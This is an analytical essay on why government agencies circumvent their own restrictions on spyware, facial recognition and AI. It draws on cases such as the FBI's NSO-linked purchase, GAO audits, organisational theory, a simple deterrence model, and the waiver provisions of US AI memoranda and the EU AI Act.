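# Why government agencies go around their own restrictions on AI and other powerful technologies

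## What counts as an agency going around its own rules

Governments restrict which technologies their own departments, police forces and armies may use. Some rules forbid a product outright, while others allow it only after a security review or only for certain purposes. Agencies sometimes break these rules, and sometimes they do not know whether they have. In April 2023 the New York Times revealed that a contractor, Riva Networks, had bought a phone-tracking tool for the US government from NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company that the Commerce Department had blacklisted days before the deal. White House officials said they knew nothing of the contract and asked the FBI to find out which agency was responsible for it. The New York Times article *Who Paid for a Mysterious Spy Tool?* (Mazzetti, Bergman and Goldman, 2023) reported that the inquiry found it was the FBI itself. The FBI says that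 Riva misled it, and that the FBI director ended the contract when he learned what the tool was.

The FBI case counts as an agency breaking its own rules only if the blacklist applied to the FBI and someone there knew whose tool it was.

### Whose rule it is, and whom it protects

A government body's own restrictions are the binding rules that it, its superiors or its legislature have set on which technologies it may use, or how it may use them. Circumvention means using a restricted technology without meeting the rule's conditions, either by breaking the rule or by taking a route that its drafters failed to cover. The definition includes both because an agency with good lawyers may be able to get around a rule without breaking it.

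Security and procurement rules protect the government. For example, a supply-chain risk designation is a formal US finding that a supplier's products could endanger government systems, and it allows agencies to exclude that supplier. Privacy and rights rules protect people outside the government, so they are the ones harmed when an agency breaks those rules. An agency that installs insecure software endangers its own files, which gives it a reason of its own to stop. When a police force runs facial recognition searches without authority, the harm falls on strangers, most of whom will never know about the searches.

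*Executive Order 14093*, which President Biden signed in March 2023, bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that endangers either the government or people. Spyware might endanger the government if, for instance, a foreign power has used the same product to break into American officials' computers. It might endanger people if, for instance, a foreign government has used the vendor's products against journalists or dissidents. An agency that checks only for risks to the government does not fully comply with the order.

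It also matters who can change the rule. An agency can rewrite its own directive, as the Department of Homeland Security did in October 2026, when it gave its chief AI officer power to waive any requirement, including bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). When the rule is a statute or a presidential order, the agency must persuade someone else to change it or find a way around it. Even these rules don't cover everything. The spyware order exempts independent regulatory agencies, and *Spy Games* (2023), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, pointed out that it does not cover spyware the government makes for itself. The firm also noted that the order does not mention state or local government, so a county sheriff who buys spyware is not circumventing it.

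### The technologies

Five technologies come up repeatedly. Commercial spyware is software sold for profit that lets a user remotely get into someone's phone or computer without consent to copy its contents, record sound or video, or track its location. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. This keeps out eavesdroppers but also leaves official archives without a readable copy unless somebody makes one. Cloud authorisation is a formal decision, made after a security review, that a government body may keep its data on a supplier's remote computers.

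Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a mathematical template and calculates how similar it is to templates from other photographs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, distinguishes two kinds of search in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021). A one-to-one search checks a face against another picture of the same person, as when a phone unlocks. A one-to-many search compares an unknown face with a gallery of photographs, and is the kind detectives use to find leads.

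A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable in existence at the time. California's 2025 statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it more precisely as a foundation model (one trained on broad data, for general output and many different tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Because a fixed number becomes outdated, the statute has a state department reconsider the definition every year from 2027. President Trump's 2026 executive order instead uses a classified process for testing cyber capabilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Outsiders can't apply that test, but they can apply California's threshold if they know how much computing went into a model.

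### Six routes to a restricted tool

The events in the table involve a harbour police force whose city council has forbidden it to run facial recognition searches. The force, the council and the events are all invented.

| Route | What happens | Invented example | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | An official uses a power in the rule to permit a departure from it | The council's rule lets the police chief permit searches in kidnapping cases, and the chief signs a permit for one | Yes, within the rule's conditions |
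| Third-party route | A contractor, another agency or a private body outside the rule uses the tool for the agency | A detective emails a photograph to the state police, who run the search | Depends on whether the rule covers indirect use |
| Reinterpretation | The agency reads the rule so that the tool falls outside it | The force's lawyer decides that "image comparison" is not facial recognition | Depends on whether the reading would survive a challenge |
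| Use past a deadline | The agency carries on after the date for stopping | The council wanted the software gone by June, and in September the force is still looking for a replacement | No, unless the rule allows extra time |
| Approval after the fact | An authority approves the tool mainly because it is already in wide use | The council learns that half the detectives rely on the software and lifts the ban | The approval is lawful, the earlier use usually was not |
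| Open breach | Staff use the tool with no legal cover | A detective logs in through a private account | No |

An agency that uses a waiver according to its terms is complying with the rule. The table includes waivers because a generous one can leave a rule with as little effect as a breach would. The waiver in the White House spyware order is narrow. Only six office-holders, including the Attorney General and the director of the CIA, may grant it. It lasts a year at most, and the official must find extraordinary circumstances and "that no feasible alternative is available". But an agency needs this waiver only for spyware that it has judged to pose significant risks. If it judges the risks acceptable, a senior official certifies this, the head of the agency explains the decision to the national security adviser, and the agency may begin using the spyware after seven days or sooner.

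Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) says it followed that ordinary procedure for its own spyware. Todd Lyons, then its acting director, wrote to members of Congress in April 2026 that he had approved a tool for the agency's investigators and certified that its use complied with the order, according to the public radio station KETR (2026). On its face, this was lawful and circumvented nothing. There are two reasons for caution. Lyons did not name the tool, so outsiders cannot compare the certificate with the vendor's record. The order also allows only a short list of officials to issue the certificate. That list includes the Secretary of Homeland Security but not the head of ICE, and KETR mentions only a certificate from Lyons.

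On paper, the same order also bars an agency from asking others, or directly enabling them, to use spyware that it has found too risky to use itself. Many rules have no such clause, so an agency can legally send the photograph to the state police even though doing so defeats the rule's purpose.

Reinterpretation often follows a change in the facts. After American investors bought Paragon Solutions, an Israeli-founded spyware company with an ICE contract, Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the change of owner had let ICE get around an order against foreign-controlled spyware. Quintin's description of the order is too narrow, because foreign control is only one of its grounds. Agencies must also weigh past misuse of the vendor's products against journalists and dissidents, whoever owns the vendor now. So the sale may have removed one objection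 to the purchase, but it could not remove them all.

Deadlines can leave agencies room to delay. The spyware order required agencies to review the spyware they already had and to stop any dangerous use, but only as soon as the agency's head thought this possible "without compromising ongoing operations". An agency whose operations never end could take a long time to comply. The usual reason for such delays is a switching cost, which is the money, time and performance an agency loses when it removes a tool it already depends on.

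An "open" breach has no legal cover. The name is slightly misleading, because the agency may keep the breach secret. How serious the breach is depends on the rule. Breaking a statute is unlawful, while breaking an internal directive may be only a disciplinary matter.

### Three questions to put to every case

Whether a case counts depends on whether the rule bound the agency at the time, whether the agency knew what it was using, and whether the restricted tool was better than the best tool the agency could lawfully have used for the same task.

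The 2021 blacklisting of NSO did not itself bar the FBI from buying the company's tools, although the technology site 9to5Mac wrote that it made them illegal for any US company or government agency to use. NSO was placed on the Entity List, which controls exports. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) explained that anyone sending the company goods or technology covered by US export rules would now need a licence, and should expect a refusal. A listing "does not create a prohibition on purchases from that entity", according to Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), although the FAQs advise buyers to be wary. There was no presidential rule on agencies' own use of spyware until the order of March 2023, sixteen months after Riva's contract. Even that order may not apply,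 because it concerns remote access to a phone or computer, and Riva reportedly exploited weaknesses in Mexico's mobile networks, which may not involve entering the phone at all.

Rules also expire, or courts strike them down. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal district judge held unlawful the government's measures against the AI company Anthropic, including a supply-chain risk designation. An agency that used Anthropic's models that year may have been defying a ban or ignoring a void one, depending on the date and the state of the litigation.

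It is hard to establish what an organisation knew. A senior FBI official told Mazzetti, Bergman and Goldman that the FBI had given Riva several Mexican phone numbers in early 2021 and believed the contractor was using a tool of its own. That may be true, but the FBI had earlier authorised the same contractor to buy a different NSO product under a cover name, which casts some doubt on the claim. More often, nobody at headquarters has asked what staff are using. When GAO questioned 14 federal agencies that used outside facial recognition systems in criminal investigations, 13 had no complete, current record of which systems their staff used. Officials at one agency said that employees used none, then polled them and learned of more than 1,000 searches. The tax service's criminal investigators said they did not track such systems because they did not own them. In cases like these, the staff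 doing the searches knew about them but the agency's leaders did not, so it is only partly true to say that the agency knew.

The argument about motive depends mostly on comparing the restricted tool with the permitted substitute. The capability gap is how much better the restricted tool does the agency's task than the substitute, and capability pressure is the push towards the restricted tool that this gap creates. Price, habit, politics and ignorance also push agencies towards restricted tools, and from outside they can look the same as capability pressure. BuzzFeed News' *A Government Watchdog May Have Missed Clearview AI Use* reports that Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photographs scraped from the internet, gave individual public employees free trials with unlimited searches. Some of those employees no doubt used it because nothing permitted worked as well, and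 others because it was free. Telling these motives apart requires evidence that someone compared the tools, such as a test, a memo explaining the purchase, or a complaint about the approved product.

If the FBI did not know that the tool was NSO's, it cannot have chosen NSO over a permitted rival for its quality, though Riva may have done so on its behalf. If the FBI did know, it may have chosen the tool because it was better, but that remains unproven until someone shows what the FBI could lawfully have used instead to find fugitives in Mexico.

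Together, the three answers help us judge a restriction's durability, meaning how long it keeps changing what agencies do once a stronger restricted tool is available. If a rule never bound the agency, we learn nothing about durability from the purchase, even a scandalous one.

### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

Secret use that nobody exposes goes uncounted, and the known gaps are larger than one might expect. In the GAO survey, staff at some agencies had to answer from memory, so the auditors cut the period they asked about from five years to two. They also left out of the public version whatever the agencies considered sensitive. Five agencies in the survey denied using Clearview AI, but BuzzFeed News found that internal company data listed people at all five as users. The entries for the Transportation Security Administration and for the tax service's criminal investigators each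 showed between 101 and 500 searches. The tax service had earlier admitted that a few people had tried the product, which suggests confusion at least as much as concealment.

Purchase records are also unreliable. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) reports that ICE closed its known contract with Paragon in January 2026, but that a third party could supply the same tool in a larger bundle of services, which would make the purchase much harder to trace. The FBI has told a journalist that it cannot find records of hacking tools whose purchase once appeared in a public database, according to 404 Media's *The FBI Can't Find Missing Records of Its Hacking Tools*.

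Compliance is even harder to see, because an agency that reads a rule and stops using a tool gives reporters nothing to write about. The follow-up to the facial recognition audit is a rare exception, known only because GAO keeps a public list of what became of its recommendations. The US Marshals Service limited its staff to approved systems in 2022. The Fish and Wildlife Service had closed all its accounts with its one outside provider by August 2023 and later said it had no plans to use such systems again. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives still had no full tracking in March 2026. GAO had recommended keeping records and assessing risks, which is easier to accept than a ban on something useful. The follow-up therefore shows that agencies can comply without making the news, but it is weak evidence that they obey bans.

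Hidden use makes circumvention look rarer than it is, while unreported compliance makes it look more common. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the known cases cannot show how often agencies go around their rules. The cases are better evidence of how agencies do it, though they tend to make superior capability look like a more common motive than it is. This is because journalists and auditors look for powerful, alarming tools, and an office that breaks a procurement rule to keep a mediocre spreadsheet program attracts no investigation.

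## Why agencies would break their own rules: theory and a simple model

A better tool is only one reason an agency might break its own rules, and scholars had proposed most of the others long before governments worried about spyware or AI. In *Wayward Governance*, Grabosky (1989) tried to explain law-breaking by Australian public bodies, but found so little theory on the subject that he borrowed much of it from research on corporate crime. He reviewed a theory close to capability pressure, by the criminologist John Braithwaite, who argued that organisations are more likely to break the law when they cannot reach their goals by legitimate means and have illegitimate means available. A detective squad with a weak approved search tool and a free login to a strong forbidden one meets both conditions.

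Grabosky's own evidence fits this theory less well than one might expect, because he attributed most of his 17 cases to negligence. The cases range from police phone tapping to a shire council's water pollution. He chose them for variety rather than at random, so they can't be used to estimate how common each cause is. But they are a reason not to assume that an agency with a forbidden tool decided to break the rule.

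### What the main theories predict

Wilson, a political scientist, argued in *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* (1989) that constraints, more than tasks, drive how senior managers run government agencies. This is nearly the opposite of the common assumption that an agency will put its mission before any rule that gets in the way. Wilson compared a motor-vehicle registry in Massachusetts with a nearby McDonald's. The restaurant's manager could replace poor workers quickly and earned more money by serving customers faster. The registry's manager could do neither, because legislators and other outsiders controlled the agency's money, staff and goals.

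If Wilson is right, the head of an agency has good reason to obey a ban that a legislature or court is monitoring, because breaking it causes trouble and using a mediocre permitted tool usually doesn't. Staff lower down may behave differently. Wilson thought government managers have weaker motives than private ones to define their subordinates' tasks, which leaves other influences to shape those tasks. We should therefore expect staff to start using forbidden tools before head office plans to use them. The gaps GAO found in agencies' records of facial recognition use fit this prediction, though neglect would also explain them.

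Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the classic account of front-line public workers. Police officers, teachers and welfare workers have more cases than they can handle and supervisors who cannot watch them closely. They invent shortcuts, and Lipsky argues that these shortcuts become the policy the public experiences. If he is right, we should expect forbidden tools to spread fastest where caseloads are heavy and supervision is thin, and staff to favour tools that save them time, whether or not the results are better.

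Other political scientists treat the gap between leaders and staff as a principal-agent problem, in which the principal wants something done and the agent does it. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?* (1999), listed three conditions under which the agent's choices leave the principal worse off: the agent can act without prior consent, the two want different things, and the principal has no effective check on what the agent does. The invented harbour police force meets all three if its detectives can download software without asking, care more about arrests and less about privacy than the council does, and know that the council will never agree on a response.

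Agencies lack an effective check more often than it might seem. Congress can overrule an agency by passing a law, but the House, the Senate and usually the president must all agree to it. McCubbins pointed out that an agency may therefore be safe from being overruled if it pleases just one of them. He also argued that agencies anticipate punishment and often restrain themselves before it comes, so a lack of punishment may mean either that overseers are weak or that agencies already fear them.

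Legislators can also arrange controls in advance. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and colleagues, 1989) described an agency's structure and procedures as an agreement between legislators and the president that limits later opportunism by any of them. By this logic, a compulsory review before purchase should restrain an agency more than a penalty afterwards, because the agency can no longer act first. The evidence for such controls is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined a reform of how Medicare, a US public health insurance programme, pays doctors. During the public consultation, the agency in charge responded more to doctors who expected to lose fees than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. A purchase review may work better than a consultation, but the result shows that a procedure can fail to steer an agency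 as its designers hoped.

Penalties and procedures have little effect on people who don't think they are doing anything wrong. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) describes such people at NASA in the years before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The shuttle's booster rockets often came back damaged. Each time, engineers first treated the damage as a heightened risk, then analysed it, found a cause they could fix, and reclassified the risk as acceptable. Each decision seemed reasonable at the time, but together they increased the amount of damage the engineers would accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

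Vaughan found that the Challenger managers had broken no rules, so theirs is not a case of circumvention. But the same process could weaken a restriction on technology. Staff use an unapproved tool in an emergency, nothing bad happens, and they need less of an excuse to use it again. If breaches happen this way, staff will use the tool openly, and tougher penalties will do little because nobody thinks the penalties apply to them. Even a disaster may not end the practice. After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, the investigating board issued a report that echoed the findings on Challenger, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

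A restriction's effect can also change while its wording stays the same. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen argued that how a rule changes depends on whether its defenders can block change and how much discretion people have in interpreting and enforcing it. The table gives their four predictions, with invented examples from the harbour police.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
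|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block change** | Layering: new rules sit beside the old ones. The council keeps its ban and adds an exception for missing children. | Drift: circumstances change and nobody updates the rule. The ban covers faces, and software now recognises people by their walk. |
| **Defenders cannot block change** | Displacement: new rules replace the old ones. The council repeals the ban. | Conversion: people apply the old rule in a new way. The force's lawyer decides that "image comparison" is allowed. |

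Discretion can strengthen a rule as well as weaken it. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress created in 1964 with deliberately weak powers. Officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, the courts read the law broadly, and the United States ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. So an ambiguous restriction on technology does not necessarily favour the agency, and much depends on who interprets it.

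These theories mostly concern what happens inside a government, whereas Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, examined rivalry between states. Two states may both prefer mutual restraint and still arm, because each fears that it will hold back while the other does not. The worse that outcome would be, the sooner a state gives up on restraint. Jervis mentions the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the programme thought the country could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly end in catastrophe.

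An army or intelligence service that expects a foreign rival to use a forbidden tool may reason as the bomb's supporters did, even if the tool is only slightly better than the permitted substitute. We should then expect security agencies to abandon restrictions sooner than a parks department would, and to mention rivals when they justify it. The analogy is imperfect because Jervis was writing about states, which have no authority above them, while an agency does. The justifications also deserve scepticism. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built one, but did not consider that neither might.

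### A model of the decision

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated law-breaking as an ordinary economic choice. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more utility from it, meaning more satisfaction on average, than from other uses of their time and resources. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

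where Y is the gain from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment in money terms, and U converts money into satisfaction. For someone who is indifferent to risk, U can simply equal the amount of money, and the formula shrinks to Y − p × f. The offence then pays whenever the gain is larger than the punishment multiplied by its probability.

An agency's gain from a restricted tool has two parts. G is the capability gap, and K is the switching cost, which is zero if the agency doesn't have the tool yet. Let p be the probability that someone discovers a breach, which depends partly on whether overseers inspect routinely or wait for complaints, and let S be the sanction, including lost funds and damaged careers. Unlike Becker's offender, the agency may also have a lawful way to get what it wants. It can apply for a waiver, at a cost W in paperwork, delay and unwelcome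 attention. It keeps or adopts the tool when

G + K > the smaller of W and p × S

and it takes whichever route is cheaper. All the numbers below are invented, and G, K, S and W are in the same arbitrary unit.

| Invented case | G | K | p | S | p × S | W | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak detection | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 20 | Breaks the rule (10 is more than 5) |
| Better detection | 10 | 0 | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 20 | Complies (10 is less than 15) |
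| Better tool | 20 | 0 | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 20 | Breaks the rule (20 is more than 15) |
| Cheap waiver | 20 | 0 | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 3 | Gets a waiver (3 is less than 15) |
| Tool already in use | 10 | 6 | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 20 | Breaks the rule (16 is more than 15) |

As the tool improves, the agency starts breaking a rule it used to obey, even though nobody has relaxed the rule or its enforcement. This is a problem for any restriction on a technology that improves quickly. Suppose the gap starts at 2 and doubles every year, with p × S at 15 and W at 20. The agency complies while the gap is 2, 4 and 8, and breaks the rule when it reaches 16. If overseers double the chance of discovery to 0.6, p × S rises to 30, but the agency complies for only one more year. When the gap reaches 32, it applies for a waiver instead of breaking the rule, because W is lower than the new expected penalty.

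Lowering the cost of a waiver can reduce breaches but also increase use of the restricted tool. At a cost of 3, the agency with a gap of 20 would seek a waiver instead of breaking the rule. An agency with a gap of only 10 would also seek one, though it would otherwise have complied and done without the tool. If the council banned facial recognition to protect residents' privacy, the lower cost benefits residents only if the waiver's conditions make the searches less harmful.

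Because of the switching cost, an agency that already depends on a tool may keep it under a rule that would have stopped it from adopting the same tool. In the example, a switching cost of 16 would be enough to cause a breach even if the capability gap were zero. So when an agency keeps using a forbidden tool past a deadline, that alone doesn't show that the tool was any better.

### What the model leaves out

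Detection and punishment are interchangeable in the model, so a 10% chance of losing 150 deters the agency exactly as much as a 30% chance of losing 50. Real offenders may respond more to one than to the other. Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment, and he showed that this would be true of people who like risk. Research that Vaughan reviews suggests the opposite for managers, who seem to pay most attention to how bad the worst outcomes could be. It is unclear which pattern fits public agencies, so a reformer can't use the model to choose between more inspectors and harsher penalties.

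A more basic objection is that agencies may not calculate at all. Vaughan reports that Grabosky found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only 2 of his 17 cases. She also quotes Sally Simpson, a researcher on corporate crime, who concluded that "managers, for the most part, do not think in deterrence terms". Other surveys Vaughan cites found some deterrent effect in some situations. Becker defended his approach by saying that it never assumed perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. That defence is fair if people respond roughly to costs and benefits, even without adding them up. It fails when staff have forgotten that a rule exists, because p and S then can't influence their decisions.

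The model also treats the agency as one person. In practice the detective gets the benefit of the tool and the police chief takes most of the blame. If a detective risks only a reprimand, counted as a penalty of 5, a 30% chance of discovery makes the expected penalty 1.5. That is far below the gap of 10, so the detective gains by breaking the rule even though the force as a whole would do better to comply. A chief who would rather not know what the detectives are doing makes this worse.

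Many officials also obey the law out of a sense of duty, and would do so even if nobody were watching. Becker allowed for this only by including people's willingness to break the law in a catch-all variable with income and other influences. The model could instead include a separate term, D, for the discomfort of breaking the law, so that an agency would break a rule only if the benefit exceeded p × S + D. In the weak-detection case, where p × S is 5 and the benefit is 10, an agency whose officials put D at 6 would comply, because 5 plus 6 is more than 10.

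Treating D as a fixed number is still too simple. Grabosky describes what the scholars Robert Kagan and John Scholz called "political citizens", organisations that generally obey the law but break rules they consider arbitrary or unreasonable. Staff who think a ban is silly may feel little duty to follow it. Vaughan cites later work by Grabosky in which a deterrent approach sometimes reduced compliance, so in the model, overseers who raise p may also lower D. A sense of duty can even lead staff to break a rule, as when a detective believes that finding a missing child matters more than the council's rule. *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) quotes Wilson as writing that "Government agencies are not billiard balls". He objected to theories that reduced officials to a single motive, and thought agencies' choices reflected the full range of incentives on them.

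### Telling capability pressure from its rivals

If capability pressure explains a breach, staff should start using the restricted tool when it becomes more capable than the permitted substitute, and no new users should adopt it once the substitute is as capable, even if prices, enforcement and leaders stay the same. Existing users may keep using it because of switching costs. Each rival explanation implies a different pattern.

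Price is the easiest explanation to check. If staff use a forbidden tool because it is free, they should drop it when the supplier starts charging. Wilson's work gives some reason to doubt that price matters much to a whole agency, since most agencies must return unspent money to the Treasury and so gain little by saving it. Price may matter more to an individual detective with no budget.

Convenience is harder to separate from capability. An agency must usually advertise for bids and accept the lowest, as Wilson described, while an employee can open an account on a website in minutes. The best test is to give staff the permitted tool, already installed. If they switch to it even though it does the job less well, they were using the forbidden tool for convenience. But speed is sometimes part of the job. A translation that arrives a day late may be useless to an interrogator, so an investigator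 needs to decide what counts as doing the job well before comparing the tools.

If staff stop using a restricted technology soon after a clear instruction, they probably hadn't known about the rule or hadn't understood it. Using private accounts or cover names suggests that they knew and understood the rule. Open use is weaker evidence because it fits both ignorance and normalised deviance. An instruction helps to distinguish the two, since people who have come to believe a rule no longer applies will often carry on after a reminder.

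Weak enforcement gives an agency the opportunity to break its own rules but not a motive. The motive may be that the restricted tool is more capable. If staff break the rule as readily for mediocre tools as for excellent ones, weak enforcement explains most of the violations. If they break it only for tools that clearly outperform the permitted ones, capability pressure is the better explanation, even if more inspections would have stopped them.

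Conflict between leaders can lead an agency to break a rule for reasons that have little to do with the tool. A minister may want an agency to use a product that the legislature has banned, or a president may ban one that the agency's own chief wants to keep. If such an agency needs to please only one powerful party, as McCubbins suggests, it may be able to follow its protector and ignore everyone else. In that case, use of the tool would start or stop when leaders change or settle their dispute, even if the technology has not changed. Agencies without a protector would obey the same ban, even if the tool would help them just as much.

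## What AI rules for government allow through waivers and exemptions

The people who draft a rule have much control over how burdensome a waiver is for an agency, because they choose who may grant it, on what grounds and for how long, and who must be told.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issues the main rules on AI for US agencies outside national security. One of them, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, required safeguards for AI that heavily influences decisions about people's rights or safety. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers military and intelligence systems, and Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. The European Union's AI Act of 2024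 binds both companies and public bodies.

| Rule | What it requires or forbids | Who may lift it | Ground | Time limit | Who gets notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Safeguards for high-impact AI | The agency's chief AI officer | The safeguard would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | None, but the officer must recertify every year | OMB within 30 days, and the public in summary |
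| NSPM-11 | Ending contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies | The agency, through a process its head sets up | National security makes the relationship necessary | One year | Two White House advisers within 30 days |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Senior review of autonomous weapons | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | Urgent military need | None stated | The directive requires no public notice |
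| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No live facial recognition by police in public places | A judge or independent authority, if national law allows exceptions | Finding certain victims, missing people or suspects, or preventing grave threats | Each authorisation sets its own | Regulators, after each use |

### The budget office's rules

M-25-21 calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, and someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must be able to appeal to a human, and users and the public must be able to give feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements,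 and had to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet them.

A chief AI officer who wants to waive one of these safeguards must explain in writing why the safeguard would do more harm than good for that system, and can't delegate the decision. But M-25-21 also makes the officer responsible for promoting AI within the agency, which gives them a professional interest in waiving safeguards that hinder its use. The officer can also renew a waiver every year indefinitely.

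M-25-21, unlike the White House's spyware order, lets an official grant a waiver without asking whether a fully compliant product would have done the job. Even a complete file of waivers might therefore contain no evidence that compliant products fell short.

An agency can avoid the safeguards without a waiver. M-25-21 presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including police facial recognition and crime forecasting, but an official can rebut the presumption with a written explanation to the chief AI officer. Pilot projects are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, though the memorandum sets no maximum for either limit. The safeguards also don't apply to intelligence agencies or to AI used as part of a national security system.

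M-25-21's companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers how agencies buy AI, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. M-25-21 also recommends some contracting practices, such as testing a vendor's product under real conditions and stopping the vendor from training on government data without permission. Because these are recommendations, an agency can ignore them without a waiver.

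### National security systems and autonomous weapons

Until June 2026, NSM-25, a Biden administration memorandum, governed AI in national security systems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, noted in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the accompanying framework prohibited certain uses. A new memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. It forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this adds little, because unlawful surveillance was already prohibited. It left the detailed requirements to a later policy and a classified annex, so outsiders may never see some of the exceptions.

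NSPM-11 is tougher on suppliers. It requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against such policies, unless they grant an exception of up to a year, which the agency head must personally report to the White House. In March 2026, the Pentagon had already provided for exemptions from its own ban on one AI company's products. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) described the administration's June directives as a turn towards caution, while EPIC saw a removal of safeguards. Both readings have some basis in the text, because the memorandum tightened control over companies while removing limits on what agencies could do with their products.

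In the same memorandum, the White House was unusually direct in acknowledging capability pressure. It gave military and intelligence leaders 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models, "closing the capability gap" between the public and national security staff. An analyst who can use a better model at home than at work has reason to resent the approved one. The White House responded by trying to improve the approved models, which reduces the temptation to use others without relying on enforcement.

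Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though people often think it does. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary can waive that review, but not the separate legal review.

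Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The directive's definitions may matter as much as its waiver. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If only the drone or missile counts, a commander might adopt powerful targeting software without the senior review or a waiver. NSPM-11 ordered the department to issue a new version of the directive by early September 2026 and to review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described how the order put an obscure policy document at the centre of a debate about military AI.

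### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act gives the decision to someone outside the police. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned police from using live facial recognition, or similar remote biometric identification, in public places. Member states may pass laws allowing it for a few purposes:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to life
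- locating suspects in listed serious crimes

A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police may begin without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If the application is rejected, they must stop and delete the results.

The ban covers only live identification. Detectives who run a day-old recording through the same software face the Act's less strict rules for high-risk systems. Other prohibitions in Article 5 have no police exception, including the ban on building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet.

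Article 2(3) is much broader than any of these exceptions. It excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses it, and nobody has to apply for the exclusion or report relying on it. Because the use must be exclusive, a system that an intelligence service lends to ordinary detectives becomes subject to the Act again. But the government using the system first decides whether its purpose qualifies, and secrecy may keep anyone else from questioning that decision.

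### How many waivers agencies disclosed

Most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The 2024 inventory appeared under an earlier OMB memorandum, which let agencies ask for more time to comply. Burgan reports in *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* that, in an early count, 206 of the 227 uses that agencies had identified as affecting rights or safety received extensions of up to a year. M-25-21, which replaced that memorandum, has no procedure for individual extensions but gave every agency another year to comply.

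The 2025 inventories listed about 3,600 AI uses, 445 of them high-impact, and disclosed hardly any waivers. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and reported that the Energy Department was one of the few with a waiver in use. The waiver exempted a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool, which searches documents for lessons learned, from independent review. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it appears to have waived a requirement that didn't apply.

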